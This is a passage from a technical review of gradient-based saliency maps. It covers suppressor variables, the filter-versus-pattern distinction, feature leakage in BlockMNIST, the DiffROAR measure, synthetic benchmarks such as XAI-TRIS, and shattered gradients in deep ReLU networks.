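The signal and the interference are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has to predict $s$. The best linear model is $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$, with weights $w = (1, -1)$, because the subtraction cancels the interference and leaves exactly $s$. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses the same two features. It also describes a medical example in which a model predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region, and predicts it best when it also relies on a noise probe from an unaffected region.

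A model that has only $x_2$ can do no better than predict 0, which gives a mean squared error of 1. With only $x_1$, the best linear prediction is $x_1/2$, with an error of 0.5. With both features the error is 0, so $x_2$ is a suppressor variable, useless on its own but helpful in combination with $x_1$.

At $x = (3, 2)$ the interference is 2, the signal is 1 and the output is 1. The gradient map is $(1, -1)$ and gradient×input is $(3, -2)$. Both describe the model correctly. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises the output from 1 to 3, which matches its contribution of −2. But someone who uses the maps to locate the signal will wrongly conclude that the second sensor records it too.

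*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could mislead a clinician. Suppose a blood marker reveals a disease, and its normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. An accurate model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex gets a nonzero coefficient. The clinician may wrongly infer that sex is related to the disease, or even causes it.

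### Filters and patterns

Researchers in brain imaging often use linear classifiers. According to Gotsopoulos et al. (2018), they typically display either the weights or the product of weights and input, which are the gradient and gradient×input maps of a linear model. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, examined which methods support conclusions about the brain. For example, a surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a cognitive function originates, but a weight can be large at a location unrelated to that function.

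Their solution is to distinguish a filter from a pattern. The filter is the weight vector $w$, which specifies how to extract the signal from the data. The pattern $a$ describes how the signal appears in the data, that is, how much each feature changes on average when the output rises by one unit. To find it, one turns the model around and predicts the features from the output, $x = a f(x) + \varepsilon$. Least squares gives

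$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, f(x))}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))} = \frac{\Sigma w}{w^T \Sigma w}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. In the two-sensor example the features have variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1, so their covariances with the output are

$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

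The output has variance 1, so the pattern is also $(1, 0)$. The suppressor's entry is zero because its covariance with $x_1$ cancels against its own variance, which enters with a negative weight.

The pattern depends on the data as well as the weights, so a backward pass through the model can't produce it. If the features are uncorrelated, $\Sigma$ is diagonal and each entry of the pattern is the weight times the feature's variance, up to a common factor. A feature with a nonzero weight is then always correlated with the output. Suppressors can therefore occur only when features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels nearly always are.

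### How shared noise turns the weight vector

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, explain the same effect geometrically. Their toy data have the form

$$x = a_s\, y + a_d\, \epsilon, \qquad a_s = (1, 0), \quad a_d = (1, 1)$$

where $y$ is the target, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and the vectors $a_s$ and $a_d$ are the directions in which the signal and the noise move the features. They call the noise term $a_d\,\epsilon$ the distractor. To recover $y$ exactly, the weights must satisfy $w \cdot a_s = 1$ and $w \cdot a_d = 0$. The second condition puts the weight vector at a right angle to the distractor, wherever the signal is.

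| Signal direction | Distractor direction | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, −0.5) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (1, −2) |
| (1, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (2, −2) |

In the first three rows, the signal is only in the first feature, but the weight vector changes direction with the distractor. In the third row, the suppressor has twice the weight of the informative feature because it contains the noise at half strength, so the model has to double it before subtracting. The last row has the same distractor as the first but a different signal, and the weights double without changing direction. With two features, the distractor alone determines the direction of the weight vector, apart from its sign. With more features, it doesn't fully determine the direction, but Kindermans and colleagues still consider it the main influence.

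Noise that is independent in each feature has the opposite effect. No choice of weights can subtract it, and if there is no distractor, the smallest weight vector that recovers the signal points in the signal's own direction. Most data probably contain both kinds of noise. If we add independent noise of variance $\tau^2$ to each feature of the toy data, the optimal weights are proportional to

$$\left(1,\; -\frac{1}{1 + \tau^2}\right)$$

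The suppressor has half the weight of the informative feature at $\tau^2 = 1$ and a tenth at $\tau^2 = 9$, because a larger $\tau^2$ makes it a poorer measurement of the shared noise, and subtracting it adds more noise of its own. How badly a gradient map misplaces the signal therefore depends on how much of the noise the features share.

Gradient×input also contains the distractor. Writing $\odot$ for multiplication feature by feature, and splitting the input into its signal part and its distractor part, Kindermans and colleagues get

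$$w \odot x = w \odot (a_s y) + w \odot (a_d \epsilon)$$

At $(3, 2)$, gradient×input is $(3, -2) = (1, 0) + (2, -2)$. The second part sums to zero, so it doesn't affect the output, but it still changes the individual entries. They regard the first part as the correct attribution and think the second makes such maps look noisy in deep networks.

Their correct attribution is also a contribution relative to a baseline. The input $(2, 2)$ has the same noise as $(3, 2)$ but no signal. With $(2, 2)$ as the baseline $\bar{x}$, $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$ gives $(1, 0)$. So in a linear model, their criticism of gradient×input concerns its implied baseline of zero. An ordinary dataset doesn't separate each input's noise from its signal, so their method, PatternAttribution, uses patterns to estimate the noise from the training data.

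### Closed formulas for both maps

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculate what many methods give for any amount of correlated noise. ("XAI" stands for explainable artificial intelligence.) The target $y$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The first feature is $x_1 = y + \eta_1$ and the second is $x_2 = \eta_2$, where the two noise terms have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The optimal classifier is linear. Scaled to length one, its weights, and therefore its gradient map, are

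$$w = \alpha \left(1,\; -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\, s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

Gradient×input is

$$w \odot x = \alpha \left(x_1,\; -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\, x_2\right)$$

The paper derives this expression as the SHAP value under the assumption of independent features, which equals gradient×input here because both features average zero. Unless $c$ is zero, the gradient map gives the suppressor a nonzero value, and so does gradient×input at every input where $x_2$ isn't zero. The pattern gives it exactly zero for every $c$. (For the informative feature, the covariance with the output is $\alpha(1 + s_1^2(1 - c^2))$. The paper prints $\alpha s_1^2(1 - c^2)$, the covariance within one class.)

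Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem, because the suppressor can rank first. With $c = -0.8$, $s_1^2 = 1$ and $s_2^2 = 0.15$, the weights are about 0.44 for the informative feature (printed as 0.42) and 0.90 for the suppressor. The ratio of the suppressor's weight to the informative feature's is $|c|\, s_1/s_2$. It grows without limit as $s_2$ shrinks, since a fainter recording of the noise needs a larger coefficient.

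Gradient×input is less vulnerable to this, because the suppressor's small values offset its large weight. Across the data, the standard deviation of the suppressor's contributions is $\alpha |c| s_1$, and that of the informative feature's contributions is $\alpha\sqrt{1 + s_1^2}$, which is always larger. In the example, they are about 0.35 and 0.62. For a single input, the suppressor's contribution can still be larger in magnitude, and the result applies only to this model with one informative feature and one suppressor.

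Tests that remove or shuffle features don't identify suppressors either. In the two-sensor example, dropping the second feature from the model raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1, and shuffling its values raises it to 2. Wilming and colleagues derive formulas for both tests and find the same behaviour whenever the noise is correlated. A map that highlights a suppressor will therefore tend to do well in these tests, which is the right result if the map is meant to describe the model. By contrast, methods that use averages give the suppressor zero. They average the output over all inputs with the same value of a feature and check whether this average varies with the feature. With the two sensors, the average output is 0 whatever the value of $x_2$.

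### A benchmark with small images

To measure the effect with many pixels, Wilming and colleagues generated images of 8 by 8 pixels for *Scrutinizing XAI* from the formula

$$x = \lambda_1\, a\, y + \lambda_2\, d\, \rho + \lambda_3\, \eta$$

Here $y$ is the class, −1 or 1, and $a$ is the signal pattern, with a blob in the upper left corner and another of opposite sign in the lower left. The distractor pattern $d$ has blobs in the upper left and upper right, and its strength $\rho$ varies randomly from image to image. The noise $\eta$ is correlated across pixels. The right half of the image is thus unrelated to the class, but a classifier can use the upper right corner to subtract the distractor from the upper left.

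They scaled the three components to the same overall size before applying the factors $\lambda$, which add up to 1. The signal factor $\lambda_1$ took five values from 0 to 0.08, and they split the rest equally between the distractor and the noise. Even at the highest setting, the distractor and the noise were each almost six times as large as the signal (0.46 against 0.08). At each setting they created 100 datasets of 1,000 images, trained linear classifiers on 800 images and tested them on the other 200. Test accuracy was at chance when $\lambda_1$ was 0 and nearly perfect when it was 0.08.

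The comparison covered the weights, the pattern and more than ten other methods, including the basic rule of LRP, which is the same as gradient×input in a linear model. A pixel counts as important if the signal pattern is nonzero there. Wilming and colleagues took the absolute values of each map and calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen important pixel has a higher value than a randomly chosen unimportant one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect map gives 1. Their second score was the share of important pixels among those above a threshold, which was set so that at least 90% of the unimportant pixels fell below it.

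| Map | Result with signal present |
|---|---|
| Pattern | AUROC close to 1 at the highest signal strength |
| Gradient | Below the pattern methods; in single images, next after two methods based on patterns |
| Gradient×input (basic LRP) | Moderate |
| LIME and permutation importance | AUROC of about 0.6 |

LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs near one input. Only PatternNet, which backpropagates patterns in place of weights, and PatternAttribution did better than the gradient on single images. When the data contained no signal, no method did significantly better than chance.

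In the example maps, both the gradient and gradient×input marked the upper right corner, even when the classifier was almost perfect. Gradient×input gave this corner about as much importance as the upper left, where signal and distractor overlap, and much more than the lower left, which contains only signal. This is probably because gradient×input multiplies each weight by the pixel's value. The distractor makes the upper right pixels vary strongly, while the weak signal adds little to the lower left pixels. In the formulas above, the informative pixel also contained the shared noise, so its contributions were never this small.

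In a second version, Wilming and colleagues removed the lower left blob, so that the distractor covered the whole signal. Only 8 of the 64 pixels were now important, and the classifier depended more on the upper right corner to remove the distractor. The precision of the methods that assign importance to suppressors fell considerably.

The benchmark shows that neither map reliably locates the signal in such data. It is not evidence that either map misdescribes the classifier, because the list of important pixels comes from the data and would be the same for any classifier. The pattern also has an advantage here, because the formula that generates the images is the kind of model it estimates. Wilming and colleagues note that, for these data, each pixel's covariance with the class is enough to identify the important pixels without a classifier. They built the images to contain a strong suppressor,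 and they say that the effect of suppressors in real applications is hard to estimate and may vary considerably.

### Should a map show suppressors?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. They call this the statistical association property and consider it necessary for most uses of explanations, such as checking a model against expert knowledge or finding new hypotheses about a disease. In one example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model corrects for age. A doctor who sees a high importance score for age may reject the model as unsound or conclude that age is related to the disease.

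They also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor. In the two-sensor example, the output equals $s$, which is independent of $x_2$. If the interference rises by 1, both sensors rise by 1 and the output stays the same. The output changes only if someone alters $x_2$ and leaves $x_1$ alone, as occlusion does. Both maps describe the effect of changing $x_2$ alone, so they are misleading for someone who wants to know what would happen if the interference itself grew.

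The reply is that a map of the model should show a suppressor because the model relies on it. If the second sensor fails and reports 0, the prediction becomes $s + d$, which has a mean squared error of 1, no better than predicting 0 every time. An engineer who had only the pattern $(1, 0)$ would have no reason to protect that sensor. Haufe and colleagues partly agree, saying that a developer may want to know every feature a model uses in order to remove the ones it doesn't use. In *Scrutinizing XAI*, Wilming and colleagues also say this information may help with debugging, though they think it is not enough without knowledge of the data. Kindermans and colleagues describe maps of the function and maps of the signal as complementary.

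The reply is convincing for questions about the model, because a map that gave $x_2$ a value of zero would be wrong about what happens when the sensor fails. But Haufe and colleagues are right that neither map is enough for questions about the data, and some practical decisions require information about both the model and the data. They mention a hiring model with a nonzero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The weight may mean that the model favours one sex, or that it removes an irrelevant effect of sex from another feature.

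If $d$ in the two-sensor model is a protected attribute, removing $x_2$ makes the predictions depend on it. The output $x_1 - x_2$ is uncorrelated with $d$. But if a regulator sees the coefficient of −1 and demands the removal of $x_2$, the best remaining model is $x_1/2$, whose output has a correlation of about 0.71 with $d$.

The pattern can also highlight the wrong features. The next table compares three models on the two-sensor data. The third is a ridge regression with a penalty strength of 1.

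| Model | Mean squared error | Gradient map | Gradient×input at (3, 2) | Covariance with output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 - x_2$ | 0 | (1, −1) | (3, −2) | (1, 0) |
| $0.5\,x_1$ | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (1, 0.5) |
| $0.4\,x_1 - 0.2\,x_2$ | 0.4 | (0.4, −0.2) | (1.2, −0.4) | (0.6, 0.2) |

The second model ignores $x_2$, which is unrelated to the target, but $x_2$ has a covariance of 0.5 with the output because the output still contains interference. The pattern therefore credits $x_2$, while both saliency maps correctly give it zero. The suppressor's pattern value is zero only if the model removes the interference completely, as the optimal model does. Gjølbye and colleagues state the guarantee for linear discriminant analysis without regularisation, a standard classifier with optimal weights for data of this kind. Using the true target in place of the output would avoid the problem,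 but as they point out, the result would then explain the task and not the model.

The definition of importance considers each feature separately, so it misses features that are informative only in combination. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and symmetrically distributed around 0, and the class is the sign of their product. Neither feature alone is related to the class, so neither is important by this definition, although together they determine the class. In *Scrutinizing XAI*, Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that information can lie entirely in the dependencies between features, and leave a suitable definition for such cases to later work. A definition that included features informative only in combination would also include suppressors. In the two-sensor example, $x_2$ alone gives no information about the signal, but if we know that $x_1$ is 3 and $x_2$ is 2, we can work out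 that the signal is 1.

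## ReLU networks tested on data with planted features

Experimenters can also use artificial data to test the maps on ReLU networks. They plant a feature that determines the class, such as a shape, in every image and fill the rest with material unrelated to the class. They then train a network to classify the images and check whether its saliency maps highlight the planted feature. Because they know which pixels carry the information, they can count the wrongly highlighted ones over thousands of images. In ordinary photographs nobody knows exactly which pixels these are, so a misleading map is hard to recognise.

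The weakness of this test is that the experimenter controls the data but not what the network learns from it. A network may need only one arm of a letter-shaped pattern, or recognise a class by the empty spot where the other class has its shape. It may also use suppressors to cancel noise. When a map marks unexpected pixels, the map may be wrong, or the network may really use those pixels. The test is most convincing if the experimenter separately checks what the network responds to.

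### A digit in one of two blocks

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tests the assumption behind the absolute gradient map, that pixels with larger derivatives matter more to the prediction. Each image in its BlockMNIST dataset consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the class label. The other, the null block, contains the same square pattern of lines in every image. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or bottom.

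They used two kinds of network: a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit receives input from all units in the layer below, and ResNet-18, a convolutional network. They trained each kind both normally and adversarially, that is, on images altered within a set limit to increase the network's error. All the networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Setting the null block to zero almost never changed the predicted class, so the networks apparently use only the digit to classify an image.

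The gradient maps of the ordinary networks nevertheless marked both blocks. Those of the adversarially trained networks marked only the digit.

In a control experiment, Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top. The gradient maps of ordinary networks then highlighted the digit and left the null block almost empty. These networks had learned to recognize digits only at the top, and their accuracy fell to about 55%, close to guessing, when the digit was at the bottom. This suggests that gradient maps highlight the null block in the main experiment because the network has learned to detect digits in both positions. The results were the same for 2 against 4, for 3 against 7 and for all ten digits.

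### How a gradient shows features of other images

Shah and colleagues call this effect feature leakage. They also study it in a simpler dataset with ten pixels. In each image, one of the first five pixels is 1 or −1, which is the class, and all the others are 0. The following network classifies every image correctly:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-s), \qquad s = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

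Take the image in which the third pixel is 1. The leak arises in four steps:

1. In other training images the first pixel holds the class, so the network has to learn to raise its score when that pixel rises. The same applies to the second, fourth and fifth pixels.
2. One ReLU does this for all five pixels. It is active in the present image because of the third pixel, so its weights for the other four also affect the derivative.
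3. The derivative for the first pixel is the rate at which the score would rise if that pixel became brighter. This rate is 1, although the pixel is empty here.
4. The gradient map is therefore 1 for each of the first five pixels and 0 for the last five. It shows where the class can appear in the dataset, but not where it appears in this image.

Gradient×input gives 1 for the third pixel and 0 for all the others, because the empty pixels are zero. It would separate the blocks less cleanly in BlockMNIST, where the null block contains bright lines. If black is coded as 0, the product can be nonzero on those lines but not in the black area between them. Shah and colleagues did not test gradient×input.

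A network can also classify these images without leakage, for example

$$h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - 0.35) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i - 0.35)\big]$$

For the same image, $h$ gives a score of 0.65 and its gradient is 1 for the third pixel and 0 for the rest. A small change to an empty pixel has no effect because it stays below the threshold of 0.35. Ordinary training does not seem to find this solution. When Shah and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLUs on the ten-pixel data, the gradients gave equal weight to all five possible positions. After adversarial training with changes of up to 0.35 per pixel, the gradients singled out the informative position.

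Shah and colleagues prove a theorem about a network with one hidden layer of infinite width. It covers a more general version of the data, in which each position is a block of several pixels with a little noise and only the first half of the blocks can contain the signal. If the noise is small enough, there is a maximum-margin classifier (one that makes its least confident correct score as high as possible for a fixed total size of the weights) whose gradient has the same nonzero length in every block that could contain the signal and is zero in all the others. This is the gradient of the error, which here is the gradient of the score times a single number, so the relative sizes across blocks are the same for both.

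The theorem is relevant to training because Chizat and Bach had earlier shown that if gradient descent converges in this infinite-width setting, it converges to a maximum-margin classifier. But the theorem proves only that one such classifier leaks, not that all of them do. It also doesn't cover deeper networks, for which the evidence is the BlockMNIST experiment.

A leaking map is correct as a derivative, since brightening an empty pixel would raise the score. Shah and colleagues concede that the effect seems natural in hindsight, but point out that a user could easily conclude that the null block was important for the prediction. Other methods, including integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion, had the same problem. Occlusion uses no derivatives, so covering parts of the null block must have changed the class score, even though blanking the whole block hardly ever changed the predicted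 class. BlockMNIST is therefore strong evidence that a gradient map doesn't show where the class information is in a particular image. It is weaker evidence that the map misdescribes the network, which does respond to changes in the null block.

### DiffROAR

To find out whether the same problem occurs in real data, where the informative pixels are unknown, Shah and colleagues propose a measure called DiffROAR. It extends the remove-and-retrain test of Hooker and colleagues. They first rank the pixels of every image by the size of their derivatives in a trained network. They then make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top $k$ percent of the pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom $k$ percent, with all other pixels set to zero. Finally, they train a new network of the same kind on each copy and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way:

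$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

If the top pixels alone allow 70% accuracy and the bottom pixels 50%, DiffROAR is 20 points. A random ranking gives zero on average. A negative value means the pixels with the smallest derivatives are more useful for classification than those with the largest.

| Dataset | Network | DiffROAR after ordinary training |
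|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | MLP | Positive for every $k$ below 100% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | MLP | No better than a random ranking for most $k$ |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet-50 | Negative for $k$ below about 40% |
| ImageNet-10 (photographs in ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | Negative for $k$ below about 40% |

For adversarially trained networks, DiffROAR was positive on all four datasets and increased with the size of the changes allowed in training. On the house numbers, at $k = 10\%$, it was roughly 10 to 30 points higher than for the ordinary network.

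Shah and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks can grossly violate the assumption, but their results for three other image networks are milder. At $k = 20\%$, DiffROAR was about −5 points for DenseNet-121, 2 for Inception V3 and 1 for VGG11, compared with about 15 for adversarially trained versions. Overall, the results suggest that the size of the derivative is a poor guide to a pixel's usefulness in ordinary image networks, and that ranking pixels by it is worse than ranking them at random in only some networks.

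One variant similar to gradient×input ranks pixels by the derivative times the sign of the pixel. This score has the same sign as gradient×input but ignores the pixel's magnitude. For an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it did better than ranking by the absolute gradient for $k$ below 50%.

DiffROAR relies on the new networks learning the same features as the original one. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the measure is useless for completely redundant data. If all features are positive in one class and negative in the other, any few of them are enough to identify the class, so every ranking gets a DiffROAR of zero. The mask itself might also reveal the class. If the pixels with the largest derivatives trace the outline of an object, removing them leaves a hole of the same shape, and a new network could learn to recognise the hole. This would raise accuracy on images that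 keep only the bottom-ranked pixels, and so lower DiffROAR.

Without retraining, the results for the ResNets were similar, but the ordinary MLPs now passed the test as well. Shah and colleagues attribute such inconsistencies to masked images being unlike the training data, so they prefer to retrain.

### Two required DNA motifs

Shrikumar and colleagues tested whether gradient×input finds both parts of a signal when the class depends on their combination. They generated random DNA sequences of 200 letters and planted two motifs (short patterns), GATA and CAGATG, in each sequence of the positive class. Sequences in the negative class contained only one of the two motifs, once or twice. A convolutional network trained to separate the classes reached an AUROC of 0.907.

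They then computed the maps for correctly classified sequences. In the sequence they show, DeepLIFT gave high scores to both motifs, while gradient×input missed GATA. With one-hot inputs, this means the derivatives at the GATA letters were small.

This can happen even if the network needs both motifs. Suppose it computes a strength for each motif, $a$ and $b$, and its score is the smaller of the two:

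$$\min(a, b) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$$

At $a = 1$ and $b = 1.2$ the score is 1. The derivative is 1 with respect to $a$ and 0 with respect to $b$, so gradient×input is $(1, 0)$, even though removing either motif would reduce the score to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues don't examine whether their network works like this. They attribute DeepLIFT's better results to biases, which gradient×input leaves out.

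Another possible explanation is that the network learned to rely less on GATA than on CAGATG because GATA often appears by chance. A random sequence of 200 letters contains GATA about 0.77 times on average (197 possible positions, each with a chance of 1 in 256), so more than half of such sequences contain it at least once. CAGATG appears only about 0.05 times on average. If the planted motifs are exactly these letters, many negative sequences contain both motifs by accident, and GATA is a much less reliable clue than CAGATG. Shrikumar and colleagues report that most of the network's errors were sequences in which a motif had arisen by chance. Deleting GATA from positive sequences and recording the drop in score would have shown how much the network used it. Without that check, and with only one sequence as evidence, the experiment illustrates a real weakness of gradient×input but doesn't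 show how common it is.

### Digits with added noise

In their 2016 paper on noise, Kindermans and colleagues planted the uninformative part of the data instead. They scaled MNIST pixel values to between 0 and 1 and added random noise to each pixel, with a standard deviation between 0 and 0.8. The classifier had one hidden layer of 200 ReLUs. They computed gradient×input in the form of basic LRP.

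On clean digits, the gradient×input map was crisp and concentrated on the strokes, but it got worse as the noise increased. The gradient map looked noisier on clean digits but stayed fairly stable as the noise increased. The researchers interpret this stability as a sign that the network kept using the same pixels.

They attribute the crispness partly to the black background, whose pixels have a value of zero. With noise, a background pixel has a random value $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, so its gradient×input entry is $\varepsilon G_i$, with a typical size of $\sigma |G_i|$. At $\sigma = 0.8$, this is almost as large as the entry of a white stroke pixel with the same derivative. The background entries describe the network correctly, because the noise in those pixels is part of the weighted sum that gives the score. They mislead only a user who expects the map to show the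 digit.

The gradient map also marked places without a stroke. In a picture of a 4, it highlighted the gaps at the top and bottom, where extra strokes would turn the 4 into a 9 or an 8. Kindermans and colleagues find this sensible. Shah and colleagues describe a similar effect in BlockMNIST, which they call leakage, where the map shows missing strokes that would change the score if they were present. Gradient×input can't show such gaps on a clean image.

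The comparison uses a few example images and no numerical score, and Kindermans and colleagues call it preliminary. They ask for benchmarks in which the relevant part of the image is known.

### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) provides such a benchmark. Its 64 by 64 pixel images contain tetrominoes, shapes made of four squares, as in Tetris. The network has to tell a T from an L, or to judge how the two combine. Four types of signal are each paired with three backgrounds, giving twelve datasets of 40,000 images each. The backgrounds are independent noise in each pixel, smooth noise in which neighbouring pixels are correlated, and photographs from ImageNet.

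| Signal | What distinguishes the classes | Accuracy on smooth noise (MLP / convolutional) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | T at the top left or L at the bottom right, added to the background | 100.0% / 99.9% |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes, but multiplied with the background | 89.2% / 98.5% |
| Moving | T or L, shifted and rotated at random | 99.5% / 100.0% |
| XOR | Both shapes, with equal or opposite signs | 100.0% / 100.0% |

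A linear model can solve only the first problem. In the multiplicative one, the shape reduces the variation of the noise but leaves its average at zero, so the network has to respond to a pixel's absolute value. A ReLU network can compute this as $|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. The derivative of this function is 1 for positive pixels and −1 for negative ones, so the sign of the gradient depends on the noise. Gradient×input is $|x_i|$ in both cases.

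Clark and colleagues compare the absolute values of each map with the true position of the shapes. One of their scores is the share of the map's total importance that lies on the correct pixels. Another is based on the average distance over which one would have to move the importance to match the correct pixels. The first score has no fixed chance level. A completely uniform map gets about 12.5% on the linear problem, where the two shapes cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels, but only 1.6% on the moving one, where a single smaller shape covers 64. (These figures ignore a slight blurring of the shapes.)

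The sixteen methods include the gradient and LRP, but not gradient×input by name. Clark and colleagues ran LRP with a software library's defaults. If these defaults use the basic rule, the LRP results also apply to gradient×input. Clark and colleagues show the scores as box plots and describe the methods mainly as a group. The methods performed similarly in most settings, and the results varied so much between settings that Clark and colleagues name no best method.

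The background had a clearer effect. In most cases the maps were worse on smooth noise than on independent noise, most visibly for the moving shapes. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressors, here background pixels that are correlated with the noise inside the shape. Gjølbye and colleagues show with a small example that gradients also mark suppressors in nonlinear problems. The features are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the class is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The function

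$$f(x) = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2$$

removes the noise $d$ completely, and its gradient is $(s_2,\; s_1,\; s_1 - s_2)$. With $s_1 = 2$, $s_2 = 1$ and $d = 3$, the input is $(5, -2, 3)$ and the gradient is $(1, 2, 1)$, so the suppressor $x_3$ gets the same value as $x_1$. Gradient×input is $(5, -4, 3)$. Here the suppressor's derivative varies with the input and disappears when $s_1 = s_2$.

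Map quality also depended on the type of network, except for the linear signal, where all networks' maps were about equally good. The convolutional network had the best maps for moving shapes, while the MLP did relatively better when the shapes had fixed positions.

On smooth backgrounds, a simple edge filter that does not use the network scored higher than nearly all the methods for the moving and XOR signals. The filter finds the shapes easily because they have fairly sharp edges and the background has none. A high score on this benchmark is therefore not enough to show that a map describes the network.

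*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) makes the benchmark part of an online platform. Researchers upload a method's code, and the platform runs it on fixed trained networks and hidden test images. The platform also includes brain scans with artificial lesions and the linear data with overlapping blobs from the previous section. The paper describes a prototype and reports no scores for the gradient or gradient×input. According to the paper, the networks should ideally learn only the planted patterns, but in practice they also use other features such as suppressors.

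### Artificial lesions in brain scans

Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) compared the gradient map with their own method, PatternLocal, on both the tetrominoes and the brain scans. PatternLocal uses nearby training data to turn the weights of a local linear model into a pattern. On the tetrominoes, it clearly outperformed the gradient and the other attribution methods for the XOR and moving signals. For moving shapes on smooth noise, the edge filters did as well as PatternLocal or better.

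The brain scans are 128-by-128-pixel images from healthy adults, each with three to five bright artificial lesions. A convolutional network classified the images by whether their lesions were compact or irregular in shape, with more than 90% accuracy. The distance in the table is a fraction of the image's diagonal, so 0.124 is about 22 pixels.

| Method | Distance to the lesions (lower is better) | Share of importance on the lesions |
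|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 10.6% |
| DeepLIFT | 0.103 | 10.3% |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 6.7% |
| Edge filter (Laplace) | 0.131 | 4.4% |
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 3.1% |

The gradient did slightly better than the edge filter, but more than 90% of the importance it assigned lay outside the lesions. The baseline may explain part of the advantage of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. If black is coded as zero and is also the baseline, both methods assign zero importance to the black area around the brain, whereas the gradient can be nonzero there. Gradient×input would share this advantage, but the comparison doesn't include it.

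The ranking changed when Gjølbye and colleagues counted only the regions with the highest importance. PatternLocal then had the smallest distance, and the few highest values of the gradient-based methods were in the right place only about half the time.

### What counts as a correct map

In these studies, high accuracy didn't guarantee that a network's map highlighted the planted feature. Two networks with nearly the same accuracy could also have very different maps. The difference came from how the networks were trained in BlockMNIST, and from the type of network in the tetromino images.

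The studies define a correct map differently. Shah and colleagues count only the block that contains the digit in the given image as correct. For the linear and multiplicative tetrominoes, Clark and colleagues count the positions of both shapes, including the one left empty, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L. For the moving shapes, they count only the shape that is present.

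In the ten-pixel data, the gradient map's score depends on this choice. With the third pixel set to 1, the gradient map of $f$ marks the first five pixels equally, which Shah and colleagues consider a failure. If every pixel related to the class across the dataset counts as correct, all five qualify and the map gets a perfect score. Gradient×input marks only the third pixel, so it satisfies the first definition and also places all its importance on correct pixels under the second.

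Clark and colleagues say that their choice of correct pixels matches this dataset-wide rule for the linear, multiplicative and XOR signals. This doesn't seem right for XOR if the rule is applied to each pixel separately. Each shape is positive in half the images of either class, so no single pixel is related to the class. The shapes' pixels matter only in combination, and they count as correct because the experimenter put the signal in them.

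## What determines the look of gradient maps in trained networks

The gradient map of an ordinary image network usually looks grainy because neighbouring pixels have very different derivatives, even where the photograph is smooth. Backpropagation computes these derivatives exactly, apart from rounding, so the grain is a property of the function that the network computes. Its causes must therefore lie in the network's architecture and training.

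### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how the gradient changes with the input in untrained networks with random weights. Their simplest networks take a single number as input and have 200 ReLUs in each layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to its neighbours.

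They explain this by counting paths. The gradient adds up the weight products of all active paths. If the weights are random with mean zero, the products of two different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs are correlated only through paths active for both. Suppose each input activates half the units in every layer, and a quarter of the units are active for both. Then half of the units active for the first input are also active for the second, so each layer halves the share of common paths, and after $L$ layers the correlation is $1/2^L$.

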